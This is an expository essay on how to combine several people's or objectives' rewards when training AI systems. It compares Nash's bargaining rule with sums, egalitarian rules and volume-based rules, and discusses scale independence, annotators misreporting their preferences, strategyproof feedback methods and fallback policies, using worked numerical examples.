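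Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that methods which avoid every conflict between objectives can get stuck, because a better compromise may be reachable only if one objective first gets worse. Their method treats the objectives as negotiating players, but it adds their scores instead of multiplying their gains. When a change hurts one objective but helps the others enough, the method gives the loss less weight.

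In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, an AI judge's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness averaged 7.49 for this method and 7.03 for one that looks for updates that help every objective. The comparison did not include a product rule. If the objectives were people, the first method would let a majority's gains offset a minority's losses, at least for a time. Because it adds up the others' gains in each reward's own units, rescaling rewards can also change whose losses it discounts.

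### Gains at or below zero

The logarithm of a gain is undefined when the gain is zero or negative, and training often produces such gains. One repair is a floor, which replaces any gain below a small number with that number. Another is the softplus function,

softplus(g) = (1/κ) log(1 + e^(κg)),

which is close to g for large positive gains and slightly above zero for negative ones. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* uses softplus with κ = 5 and adds a small constant before taking the logarithm. Its tests involved a small physics model and an image generator, not language models.

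A floor and κ are both fixed numbers, so whether a gain counts as small depends on its unit. The running example shows how this can remove scale independence. The table gives the probability of choosing A, before and after dividing person 2's rewards by 10:

| Treatment of gains | Original rewards | Person 2's rewards divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Floor of 0.1 | 0.625 | 1 |
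| Softplus with κ = 5 | 0.65 | 1 |

After the division, person 2's gain is at most 0.1. The floor therefore gives every policy the same value for person 2, and the rule always chooses A. Softplus still gives the policies different values for person 2, but the differences are so small that person 1's gain decides the outcome.

The two repairs also treat losses differently. With a floor, an improvement that leaves a gain below the floor doesn't raise the reward, so training doesn't encourage it. Softplus rewards such improvements, unless the gain is so far below zero that the added constant makes their effect negligible.

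The ByteDance system largely avoids the unit problem by applying its floor after rescaling each score to run from 0 to 1. Multiplying one of the rewards by 10 then has almost no effect. But the level of the floor still determines how much a bad score lowers the combined score. If the four objectives had equal weights, a list that scored worst on one and best on the other three would get 0.0001^(1/4) = 0.1 with the floor at 0.0001. Raising the floor to 0.01 would increase this to 0.32, so good scores on the other objectives would make up for more of the bad one.

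## Who gains from the rule, and can people gain by misreporting?

People who know how a system will combine their answers can have a reason to answer dishonestly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators may want to steer the model they help train, and can do so strategically once they understand the rule.

The lie that pays depends on the rule. In the running example, the system chooses policy A with probability x, and the true values are V1 = x and V2 = 1 − 0.8x. Each of these misreports succeeds if the other person is honest:

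| Rule | Misreport | x if honest | x after the lie | Liar's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Person 2 multiplies every value by 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 → 1 |
| Egalitarian | Person 1 halves every value | 0.556 | 0.769 | 0.556 → 0.769 |
| Raw product | Person 1 lowers every value by 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.625 → 0.75 |
| Nash's rule | Person 2 claims that doing nothing is worth 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.6 |
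| Nash's rule | Person 2 claims that A is worth −1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.5 → 0.8 |

The sum favors whoever reports the largest numbers. Person 1 can undo person 2's lie by multiplying their own values by more than 8, and person 2 can then multiply again. Multiplying one's values by a positive constant doesn't change which option has the highest product, but people can still gain under the raw product by seeming badly off.

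Under Nash's rule, people can gain by lying only if they misstate how the options compare with each other or with the fallback. Person 2 can claim to like A no better than doing nothing or claim a fallback of 0.2, and the result is the same. The rule therefore gives people a reason to understate how much they like other people's favourite options.

The rule also penalises people for admitting that they need an agreement. Suppose doing nothing is really worth −1 to person 2. If person 2 says so, the system always chooses A and person 2 gets 0.2. If person 2 pretends it is worth 0, x stays at 0.625 and person 2 gets 0.5.

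When both people exaggerate, they can lose the whole benefit of cooperating. If person 1 claims that B is worth −1.1 and person 2 claims the same about A, no mixture of the two policies appears to leave both at or above the fallback, so the system does nothing and both get 0.

A person can also gain by pretending to be two people. If person 1 registers a second account and the system counts it separately, x rises to 0.833.

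### Why cautious people get less

Suppose two people are dividing one unit of a resource, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Person 1 gets a share s and values it at s. Person 2 gets the rest and values it at √(1 − s). Person 1 is risk-neutral, so they value a coin toss for the whole unit as much as half of it for certain. Person 2 is risk-averse and would accept a quarter for certain instead of the coin toss.

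Nash's rule chooses person 1's share s to maximise s√(1 − s), which gives person 1 two thirds. At an equal split, moving 0.01 of the resource from person 2 to person 1 raises person 1's value by 2% but lowers person 2's by only about 1%, because a small percentage change in a number changes its square root by about half as much. At s = 2/3, the same transfer raises person 1's value and lowers person 2's by about 1.5% each, so it no longer increases the product.

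In a real negotiation, this reflects how hard each person can bargain. Suppose they are offered an equal split, and either can hold out for 0.6 at some risk of getting nothing. Person 1 would accept a risk of up to 17%, but person 2 would accept only about 9%.

Kihlstrom and colleagues proved the general result in 1981, and Kıbrıs (2002) summarises it in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*. Under both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, a person does better if their opponent is replaced by someone who has the same preferences but is more risk-averse. Switching rules therefore doesn't solve the problem. In this example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives person 1 a share of 0.618, and relative utilitarianism gives them 0.75.

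Roth and Rothblum (1982) show in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that caution can instead be an advantage when an agreement might leave someone worse off than no agreement, because the others have to compensate a cautious person for the risk. Suppose policy A gives person 2 a 60% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 40% chance of one worth −1, for an average of 0.2. A more cautious person might value the bad outcome at −1.5, which makes A worth 0. Nash's rule then lowers x from 0.625 to 0.5, in the cautious person's favour. Rausser and Simon (2016) argue in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* that the link between caution and weak bargaining is "highly fragile" when one person is more risk-averse than the other almost everywhere instead of everywhere.

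### Is this fair when nobody is bargaining?

Cautious people concede more in bargaining because they fear that talks will break down. When a developer applies Nash's rule to a set of reward functions, there are no talks, so this reason for giving cautious people less doesn't apply. The economist Ken Binmore has written that people misunderstand Nash's axioms if they read them as criteria for a "fair arbitration scheme".

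One defence of the two-thirds split is that the numbers may measure how much good a share does each person, rather than how much they dislike risk. Person 2 reaches 58% of their highest possible value with only a third of the resource, while person 1 reaches 67% with two thirds. An equal split would be less even, giving person 2 71% and person 1 50%. But choices between gambles can't show whether someone's utility curve flattens because each extra amount satisfies them less or because they dislike risk. If the cause is dislike of risk, the rule penalises person 2 for a temperament that has no bearing on the decision.

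In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti quotes Binmore's remark and agrees with it about the axioms, but gives a different argument that Nash's rule is fair. The argument starts from a weak principle, due to Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen, that an outcome is unfair if another available outcome would be better for everyone after people swapped places. For example, values of 3 and 1 are unfair if 2 and 4 are available, because swapping the second pair gives 4 and 2.

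An arbitrator who doesn't know how people's units compare can't check this directly. In the running example, relative utilitarianism always chooses A, which gives person 1 a value of 1 and person 2 a value of 0.2. Suppose one unit for person 2 is worth 2.5 units for person 1. On a common scale, A then gives them 1 and 0.5, while Nash's choice gives them 0.625 and 1.25. The higher value is larger under Nash's choice (1.25 rather than 1), and so is the lower value (0.625 rather than 0.5), so choosing A is unfair.

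Mariotti proves that Nash's rule is the only scale-independent rule that, whatever the true units are, never chooses an outcome when swapping the two people's gains in another outcome would make both better off. Swapping the gains doesn't change their product, so that other outcome would need a larger product than Nash's choice, which already has the largest. If a rule chooses an outcome with a smaller product, some pair of units makes the choice unfair. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also fails this test.

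This argument supports the product rule even when no one actually negotiates, but only once the fallback is settled, because the principle applies to gains over the fallback. The argument also takes each person's utility curve as given, so it doesn't answer the objection about temperament.

### When everyone misreports

In the division example, person 2, who is cautious, can gain by pretending to be risk-neutral. The rule then maximises s(1 − s) and divides the resource equally, which raises person 2's true value from 0.577 to 0.707. If everyone knows which bundles each person prefers, and people may only claim to be risk-averse or risk-neutral, each person's best strategy under Nash's rule is to claim as little risk aversion as possible, whatever the others do. With a single resource, everyone claims to be risk-neutral and gets an equal share.

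Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, sees no reason why someone willing to lie would stop at claiming to be risk-neutral. If people can also claim to enjoy risk, there are many equilibria. In Gómez's version of the game, a coin toss decides who gets everything when the claims leave no convex feasible set. The cautious person can end up with any share from a quarter to a half, because each side will accept anything at least as good as the toss. Whoever commits to a claim first has an advantage. In this setting, Nash's rule guarantees each person at least half of their highest reported value, so a person can in effect demand three quarters of the resource by claiming that this share is worth only half as much as the whole.

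When there are several goods, people can also lie about which ones they prefer, but this doesn't always produce a bad outcome. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who divide several goods under a family of rules that includes Nash's. Their lies can lead to the division they would reach by honestly trading at market prices with equal budgets, apart from a technical constraint on what they can buy.

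Kıbrıs extends this analysis to more people and to public goods, which everyone shares. An AI system with a single policy is more like a public good, and the reassuring result is weaker for public goods because it needs an extra assumption about tastes. Kıbrıs gives an example where that assumption fails, using a different bargaining rule, in which misreporting leads to an outcome that leaves both people worse off than they could have been.

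### Dishonest labels

Annotators of a language model usually can't write down their utility function, but they can label responses as if they had a different one. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Each of k annotators compares n fixed pairs of responses. An annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and they can label the pairs according to false weights. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can do better in expectation by labelling falsely, whatever the others do. The aim is to maximise the annotators' average value, which is the utilitarian rule.

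The pessimistic utilitarian version of Zhong and colleagues' method isn't strategyproof. Suppose annotator 1 cares only about a response's first feature and annotator 2 only about its second. Response a is worth 0.5 to each, while response b is worth 0.75 to annotator 1 and nothing to annotator 2. The method chooses a if both label honestly. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as strongly as they like the first, a appears to be worth nothing to them, so the method chooses b and annotator 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. In a similar example, an annotator can also gain by misreporting under a method that maximises the lowest value.

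The same lie works against Nash's rule, which Kleine Buening and colleagues don't analyse. If the fallback is worth 0 to both annotators and the system can randomise, Nash's rule always chooses a when both are honest. After the lie, it chooses b half the time, which raises annotator 1's value to 0.625.

A single annotator who misreports can also reduce average value almost to zero. In another example, one annotator slightly likes response b, while the others like response a and get nothing from b. Response b also scores very highly on a feature that nobody cares about. The annotator who likes b pretends to care about this feature as strongly as the method allows, and the method switches from a to b. Using pessimistic estimates doesn't prevent this, because it happens even when the method has unlimited data and estimates the reported rewards perfectly.

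This particular lie would not change the outcome under Nash's rule, because it only multiplies the dissenter's gains. With ten annotators and a fallback worth 0 to all of them, the rule would choose b a tenth of the time whether or not the dissenter lied.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to randomised voting, under which a strategyproof voting rule can only follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or choose at random among rules of these kinds.

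For example, suppose each of ten annotators has a personal favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Choosing a random annotator's favourite produces a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice produces 9.9. Rules limited to two options don't help, because the shared choice could be any of a very large number of options. Choosing a random favourite also does badly by the standard of Nash's rule, since it gives each annotator an expected value of only about 0.1.

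### A median instead of an average

To avoid this drawback, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and accept a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each annotator's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under a pessimistic estimate of those medians. Suppose five annotators give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the fifth annotator reports 100 instead of 0.9, the average rises from 0.5 to 20.3, but the median stays at 0.5.

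The main assumption is that the system can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. Otherwise, an annotator could lie about one feature to influence another. This is a strong assumption for language models, because more detailed answers are usually longer.

Estimation errors leave annotators some incentive to lie, but the upper bound on that incentive halves when each annotator makes four times as many comparisons. This bound holds only if each annotator's comparisons cover every policy that a lie might lead to, not just the best one. The bound on the loss in average value also contains a term proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of comparisons each one makes, so keeping that term constant when k doubles requires quadrupling n.

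The median can also ignore a minority with strong preferences. If 70% of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 30% give it −10, the same split as the values in Aouad and colleagues' example, the median is 1 although the average is negative. Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee relies on the median approaching the average as more annotators join, which doesn't happen when weights are this skewed.

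Another way to limit lying is to ignore how strongly people prefer one response to another. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that standard training comes close to a strategyproof voting rule when annotators can misreport only which response they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. But Nash's rule needs the strength of each preference. Park and colleagues propose a mechanism that keeps richer feedback and sets costs on it so that honest reporting is in each annotator's interest. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical.

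### Threats and a fixed fallback

A person can change the fallback as well as lie about it. Threatening to make the other person's fallback worse can benefit the person who makes the threat, even if carrying it out would hurt both people. In the running example, if carrying out person 1's threat would leave each of them 0.4 worse off, x rises from 0.625 to 0.675. Person 1 never has to carry out the threat, because the two reach an agreement. In practice, a company might threaten to withdraw a service that other users rely on unless a shared system follows its wishes.

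Nash analysed this in 1953, as *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* recounts. In his threat game, each player chooses a threat, which is what they would do if talks failed, and Nash's rule uses those actions as the disagreement point. He showed that the two-player game has a single equilibrium, where neither player can get a better deal by changing their threat. In the running example, the part of x that depends on the disagreement point is 0.5d1 − 0.625d2. Person 1 tries to make it as large as possible and person 2 as small as possible. The threat game may predict well how powerful parties behave, but it is a poor standard for a fair arbitrator.

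A developer can remove the incentive to make threats by choosing the fallback policy in advance and refusing to change it in response to what anyone does. The fallback should be a policy, such as a published earlier model, because if the zero point is a fixed number, people can gain by lowering all their reported values, as they can under the raw product.

Fixing the policy doesn't stop people from misreporting how much they like it. Person 2 can still label comparisons so that A looks no better than the fallback, which lowers x to 0.5. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) shows that people can gain by misreporting even in a restricted setting. People share items by lottery, each item is worth 1 or 0 to each person, and the fallback gives everyone an equal chance of every item. One person can raise their true value from 1/2 to 11/20 by misreporting which items they want.

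The developer also has to decide how long the fallback stays fixed. If each new model becomes the fallback for the next one, the effect of a successful lie can become permanent. Once person 2 has lowered x to 0.5, the new fallback is efficient, so Nash's rule would keep x at 0.5 even if everyone answered honestly afterward.

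## Should differences of scale between people be ignored?

Under Nash's rule, nobody can gain by multiplying all their rewards by ten. The drawback is that the outcome also stays the same when one person really does care ten times as much.

Suppose two hospital patients, one with a mild headache and the other with severe burns, want the last dose of a painkiller. On a scale that fits both of them, going without is worth 0 to each, and the dose is worth 1 to the headache patient and 100 to the burn patient. The utilitarian rule gives the dose to the burn patient. If the headache patient gets it with probability p, the Nash product is p × 100(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, so Nash's rule gives each patient an even chance. The result would be the same if the dose were worth 1 or a million to the burn patient.

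### What the rule can still detect

Nash's rule does respond to how much a person cares about one thing compared with another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a similar point about moral theories. Without a common unit, a rule can't take into account that a decision matters more according to one theory than another, but it can take into account that a decision matters more than usual according to one of them.

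Suppose the patients also share a television, and choosing the channel is worth 1 to each. If Nash's rule covers both decisions at once, it gives the dose to the burn patient and the channel to the headache patient. This works only because the burn patient can give up the channel, which matters less to them than the dose. If the channel were also worth 100 to the burn patient, Nash's rule would give each patient half of the total value they could get, because it gives no extra weight to someone who needs everything badly.

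### Where evidence of intensity could come from

The main defence of scale independence is that learned rewards don't show who needs the dose more. A large reward value may only mean that someone answered carefully or consistently. We know from medicine and experience, not from the patients' choices, that burns are worse than headaches.

Comparison data can hide very large differences in how strongly people care. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each annotator makes one comparison, an indifferent population and a population evenly split between two passionate camps both produce a 50–50 result. Two comparisons per annotator can be enough to tell such populations apart, under some assumptions about how people's tastes vary. Response times may also help. But these methods measure strength of preference relative to a model of how people choose, so they don't show how to convert one person's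 scale into another's.

Halpern and colleagues also report how much average value a designer can lose without this information. They assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward gaps multiplied by η. When η is large and each annotator makes one comparison, every method has a worst case where the best policy's average value is about η/2 times that of the policy the method chooses. For standard reward learning, the factor is at least about η.

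Aouad and colleagues try to recover the average anyway. Their "sign estimator" fits a reward function to agree with as many choices as possible, instead of matching how often people choose each option. This works if tastes are symmetric around the average, because the majority then always prefers the option with the higher average value. In a test with 200 simulated personas, it reduced disagreement with the true average from about 12% of comparisons to 8%. It would not help a minority with strong feelings, as in their 70–30 example, because the option the minority dislikes still wins 51% of comparisons.

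A designer with outside evidence of someone's need can't account for it by multiplying that person's rewards, but could raise that person's gain to a higher power. With powers of 0.9 and 0.1, the burn patient gets the dose 90% of the time. But the same powers would also give the burn patient more influence over the television.

Taking intensity at face value risks letting a very unlikely view dominate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. Because there are so many insects, even her tiny credence that they suffer dominates the sum, and she devotes almost all her time and money to them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that this seems fanatical to many people, but they don't consider it clearly wrong.

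### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding people's values is Harsanyi's theorem. It assumes that people and society follow expected-utility theory, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. Society's value for a policy can then depend only on the list of people's values. If a system mixes two policies, each person's value for the mixture is a weighted average of their values for the two policies, and so is society's. A function with this property must be linear, so with two people, society ranks policies by

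w1V1 + w2V2,

apart from a constant. If society also favours every change that helps someone and hurts no one, both weights are positive.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the running example, V1 = x and V2 = 1 − 0.8x, where x is the probability of policy A. The weighted sum always chooses A if w2 is less than 1.25 times w1, and always chooses B if w2 is greater than that. Both results satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions. Aouad and colleagues state a version that also requires equal treatment, which gives the unweighted sum. But equal weights treat people equally only if their rewards are already on a common scale.

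Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls the theorem a "single-profile" result, meaning that it takes one fixed set of individual preferences. It therefore doesn't require the weights to stay the same when those preferences change, so relative utilitarianism can set each person's weight from that person's range.

Critics also question whether Harsanyi's theorem is about welfare. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount, Amartya Sen thought it was about utilitarianism only "in a rather limited sense". Its numbers represent choices between gambles, and it takes a further argument to show that they also measure how well someone's life is going. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, replies that words like "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning to begin with, so Harsanyi did as much as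 anyone could coherently ask. Even if this is right, the weights must still come from outside the theorem.

Nash's rule breaks Harsanyi's assumption that society follows expected-utility theory, because it can rank a mixture of two policies above both of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection in itself. Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that every Pareto efficient policy for two parties maximises some weighted sum. In practice, therefore, supporters of Nash's rule and of weighted sums disagree mainly about how to set the weights, and whether to mix policies that tie on the weighted sum.

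Critch also shows that fixed weights can be wasteful when people have different beliefs. Suppose a robot can help only one of its two owners tomorrow. Owner 1 thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and owner 2 thinks it is 20%. If the robot helps owner 1 when it rains and owner 2 when it doesn't, each owner expects an 80% chance of help. To do this, the robot must shift weight towards whoever predicted the weather better. If the weights start out equal, they become 0.8 and 0.2 after rain.

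### Comparing levels instead of gains

The egalitarian rule helps the worst-off person, so it requires a designer to compare how well off people are, whereas adding values requires comparing the sizes of their gains.

Suppose the headache patient is at −1 without the painkiller and 0 with it, while the burn patient is at −100 without it and −99.5 with it. Maximising the sum gives the painkiller to the headache patient, who gains twice as much from it, while the egalitarian rule gives it to the burn patient, who is worse off either way. If the fallback is that neither patient gets the painkiller, Nash's rule again gives each a 50% chance of getting it.

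Evidence about people's levels of welfare is sometimes easier to find than evidence about how much they would gain. A doctor can often tell who is sicker without knowing who would benefit more from a drug. But fitted reward functions don't contain evidence about levels either, because their zero points are arbitrary.

### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues score a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less, which avoids comparing gains or levels between people. Each policy corresponds to a point in a polytope, so this share is a fraction of the polytope's volume. Rescaling or shifting someone's rewards doesn't change how they rank policies, so the scores stay the same.

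In the running example, the possible policies form a triangle with corners at A, B and doing nothing. If a policy is worth V1 to person 1, that person prefers it to a share 1 − (1 − V1)² of the triangle. If it is worth V2 to person 2, the share is 1 − (1 − V2)²/0.8, as long as V2 is at least 0.2. Alamdari and colleagues propose several ways to combine such shares. One, which they call max-quantile, makes the lowest share as high as possible. Another, based on the Borda count, adds the shares.

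| Rule | x | V1 | V2 | Person 1's score | Person 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.578 | 78% | 78% |
| Borda | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 80% | 75% |
| Nash's rule, with doing nothing as the fallback | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 86% | 69% |

A policy is q-quantile fair if everyone's score is at least q. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy gives everyone a score of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many people there are. Their proof picks the policy at the polytope's centre of gravity. Branko Grünbaum's theorem says that any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so everyone likes this policy at least as much as at least 1/e of the others.

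This guarantee can leave everyone with little value. Suppose 100 people each want a different one of 100 actions. A policy that divides its time equally among the actions gives each person only 1% of their best outcome, yet each person does better under it than under about 63% of policies. No policy can give everyone a higher score.

Some of these rules are harder to compute than others. Max-quantile needs only a series of linear programmes once random sampling has estimated the volumes. Approval voting, which counts the people whose score reaches some threshold, is easy for thresholds up to 1/e because one policy can satisfy everyone. For thresholds above 7/8, no efficient method can always find the winner unless P = NP. With a threshold of 100%, even finding a good approximation is hard. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that Borda is hard too but have not proved it. The product is easier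 to maximise when the environment is known.

### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules in a simulation with five warehouses, each of which could be normal, risky or having an incident. The system could inspect one warehouse at a time. Each simulated person lost reward when incidents happened at the warehouses they cared about. The researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of people, so one person's penalties could be up to 20 times as large as another's in the five-person test and up to 40 times as large in the ten-person test.

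The results use each person's value rescaled to run from 0 at their worst policy to 1 at their best. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone gets the same. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the rescaled values.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
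| Approval, 80% threshold | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, 90% threshold | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

In the five-person test, each person cared about a different warehouse, and the utilitarian rule almost ignored one of them. Max-quantile produced the most equal results in both tests. The differences in Nash welfare between the last four rules were small, and in the ten-person test they were within the margin of error.

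The experiment doesn't show that these rules are better than Nash's, because it used Nash welfare only to score the rules and didn't test a rule that maximises it. Such a rule would be Nash's rule with each person's worst outcome as the zero point, and by definition none of the six could beat it on this measure. The comparison with the utilitarian and egalitarian rules also assumes that the random factors were meaningless. If they had represented real differences in need, rescaling the results would have hidden the benefit of responding to them.

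### What volume makes arbitrary

Volume replaces the arbitrary unit of reward with an arbitrary way of counting policies. The table shows x in the running example when the list of options changes, with Nash's fallback fixed at (0, 0):

| Options | Max-quantile | Borda | Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and doing nothing | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.625 |
| The same, with A listed twice | 0.676 | 0.714 | 0.625 |
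| A and B only | 0.5 | Any x | 0.625 |

Listing A twice creates many more policies that mostly follow A. Person 1 then needs a higher value to beat the same share of policies, and both volume rules move towards A. The copy has no effect on Nash's rule because it doesn't change which values are feasible.

Language models can word the same answer in many ways, so this problem would be hard to avoid. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy for a similar flaw in standard reward learning. The remedy gives less weight to responses that have many near neighbours, but someone must decide how to measure the distance between responses.

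Volume can also hide large differences in value. Suppose a system faces 100 equally common situations and chooses between two actions in each, one worth 1 to person 1 and the other worth 0. Most policies are worth close to 0.5 to person 1, so a policy worth 0.6 beats more than 99.9% of them. Raising person 1's value from 0.6 to 1 therefore hardly changes their Borda score, although it may matter a lot to them.

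### Do people prefer the sum or the product?

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people in the United States to choose the "best compromise" among three proposals from a health department. Each proposal gave different benefits to three equally large groups, such as shorter waiting times, cheaper visits or longer lives. In one scenario, the proposal with the largest sum saved the groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, while the one with the largest product saved each group $51.

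Some participants saw bar charts whose total area represented the sum, some saw boxes whose volume represented the product, and others saw both or neither. Each condition had 102 participants, who gave 216 answers to scenarios where the two rules disagreed and 132 to scenarios where they agreed:

| Chart | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
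|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Random guessing would give 33% in each column. Participants clearly favoured the product's option, even when the chart represented the sum. Without a chart, many seem to have found the task difficult, since only 42% chose the option that both rules recommended. Moore and colleagues also report that participants preferred the product's choices to those of the egalitarian rule and of a sum that penalises inequality.

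These results are weak evidence for scale independence, because every group's benefits were in the same unit and participants never had to decide whether to ignore a difference in need. Participants may also have thought that the first $51 matters more than the next $50. If the value of a saving is its square root, for example, the utilitarian rule also chooses the equal proposal, by 21.4 to 21.1.

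Which proposal has the higher product also depends on the zero point. Moore and colleagues multiplied the benefits without shifting them, with a minimum of 1. Adding 30 to every number in the example would give the unequal proposal the higher product, as well as the higher sum. Asking participants for the best "compromise" may also have encouraged them to look for a balanced option.

The two rules often agree anyway. When Moore and colleagues drew the benefits at random from 1 to 101, the rules disagreed in 17% of cases. They disagreed on only about 1.5% of a large collection of everyday moral dilemmas, and on 0.7% of cases from a study of how self-driving cars should behave in accidents.

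### Weights for theories and groups

When Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply Nash's rule to moral theories, they raise each theory's gain to a power equal to the decision-maker's credence in it. Splitting a theory with 50% credence into identical copies with 20% and 30% doesn't change the result, because the copies contribute g^0.2 × g^0.3 = g^0.5, where g is the theory's gain. If the decision-maker instead followed the theory with the most credence, splitting that theory could change the result by putting another one ahead.

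Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as an advantage of Nash's rule, along with not needing a common unit. Still, they tentatively prefer a weighted sum that first puts the theories on a common scale. One reason is that Nash's rule gives different answers depending on whether it is applied to decisions separately or together. Another is how it handles compromise. Suppose James is unsure whether to give his charity budget to fighting poverty or to animal welfare. Nash's rule can recommend splitting the money, but it ranks a weighted coin toss for the whole budget just as highly. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the toss.

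Splitting a group can distort the result when every group has the same weight regardless of its size. In the running example, Nash's rule chooses x = 1.25p, up to a maximum of 1, where p is the share of the total weight given to person 1's group. Suppose half of a system's users agree with person 1 and half with person 2. With one group for each side, p is 1/2 and x is 0.625. If a developer divides person 2's supporters into two groups because they speak different languages, p falls to 1/3 and x to 0.417, although nobody's preferences have changed. Merging groups has the opposite effect.

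Weighting each group by its number of members solves this problem, but it can leave a minority with very little. If 80% of users agree with person 1, the system always chooses A.

Members of a group also usually differ from one another. If a developer averages their rewards to give the group one reward function, the result again depends on the units used for each person's rewards. Suppose one member values A at 1 and B at 0, and another values A at 0 and B at 10. The group's average favours B, but dividing the second member's rewards by 100 makes it favour A. Multiplying group averages together therefore removes the effect of scale differences between groups but not within them. Using a separate factor for each person avoids this, but it requires enough data to estimate everyone's rewards.
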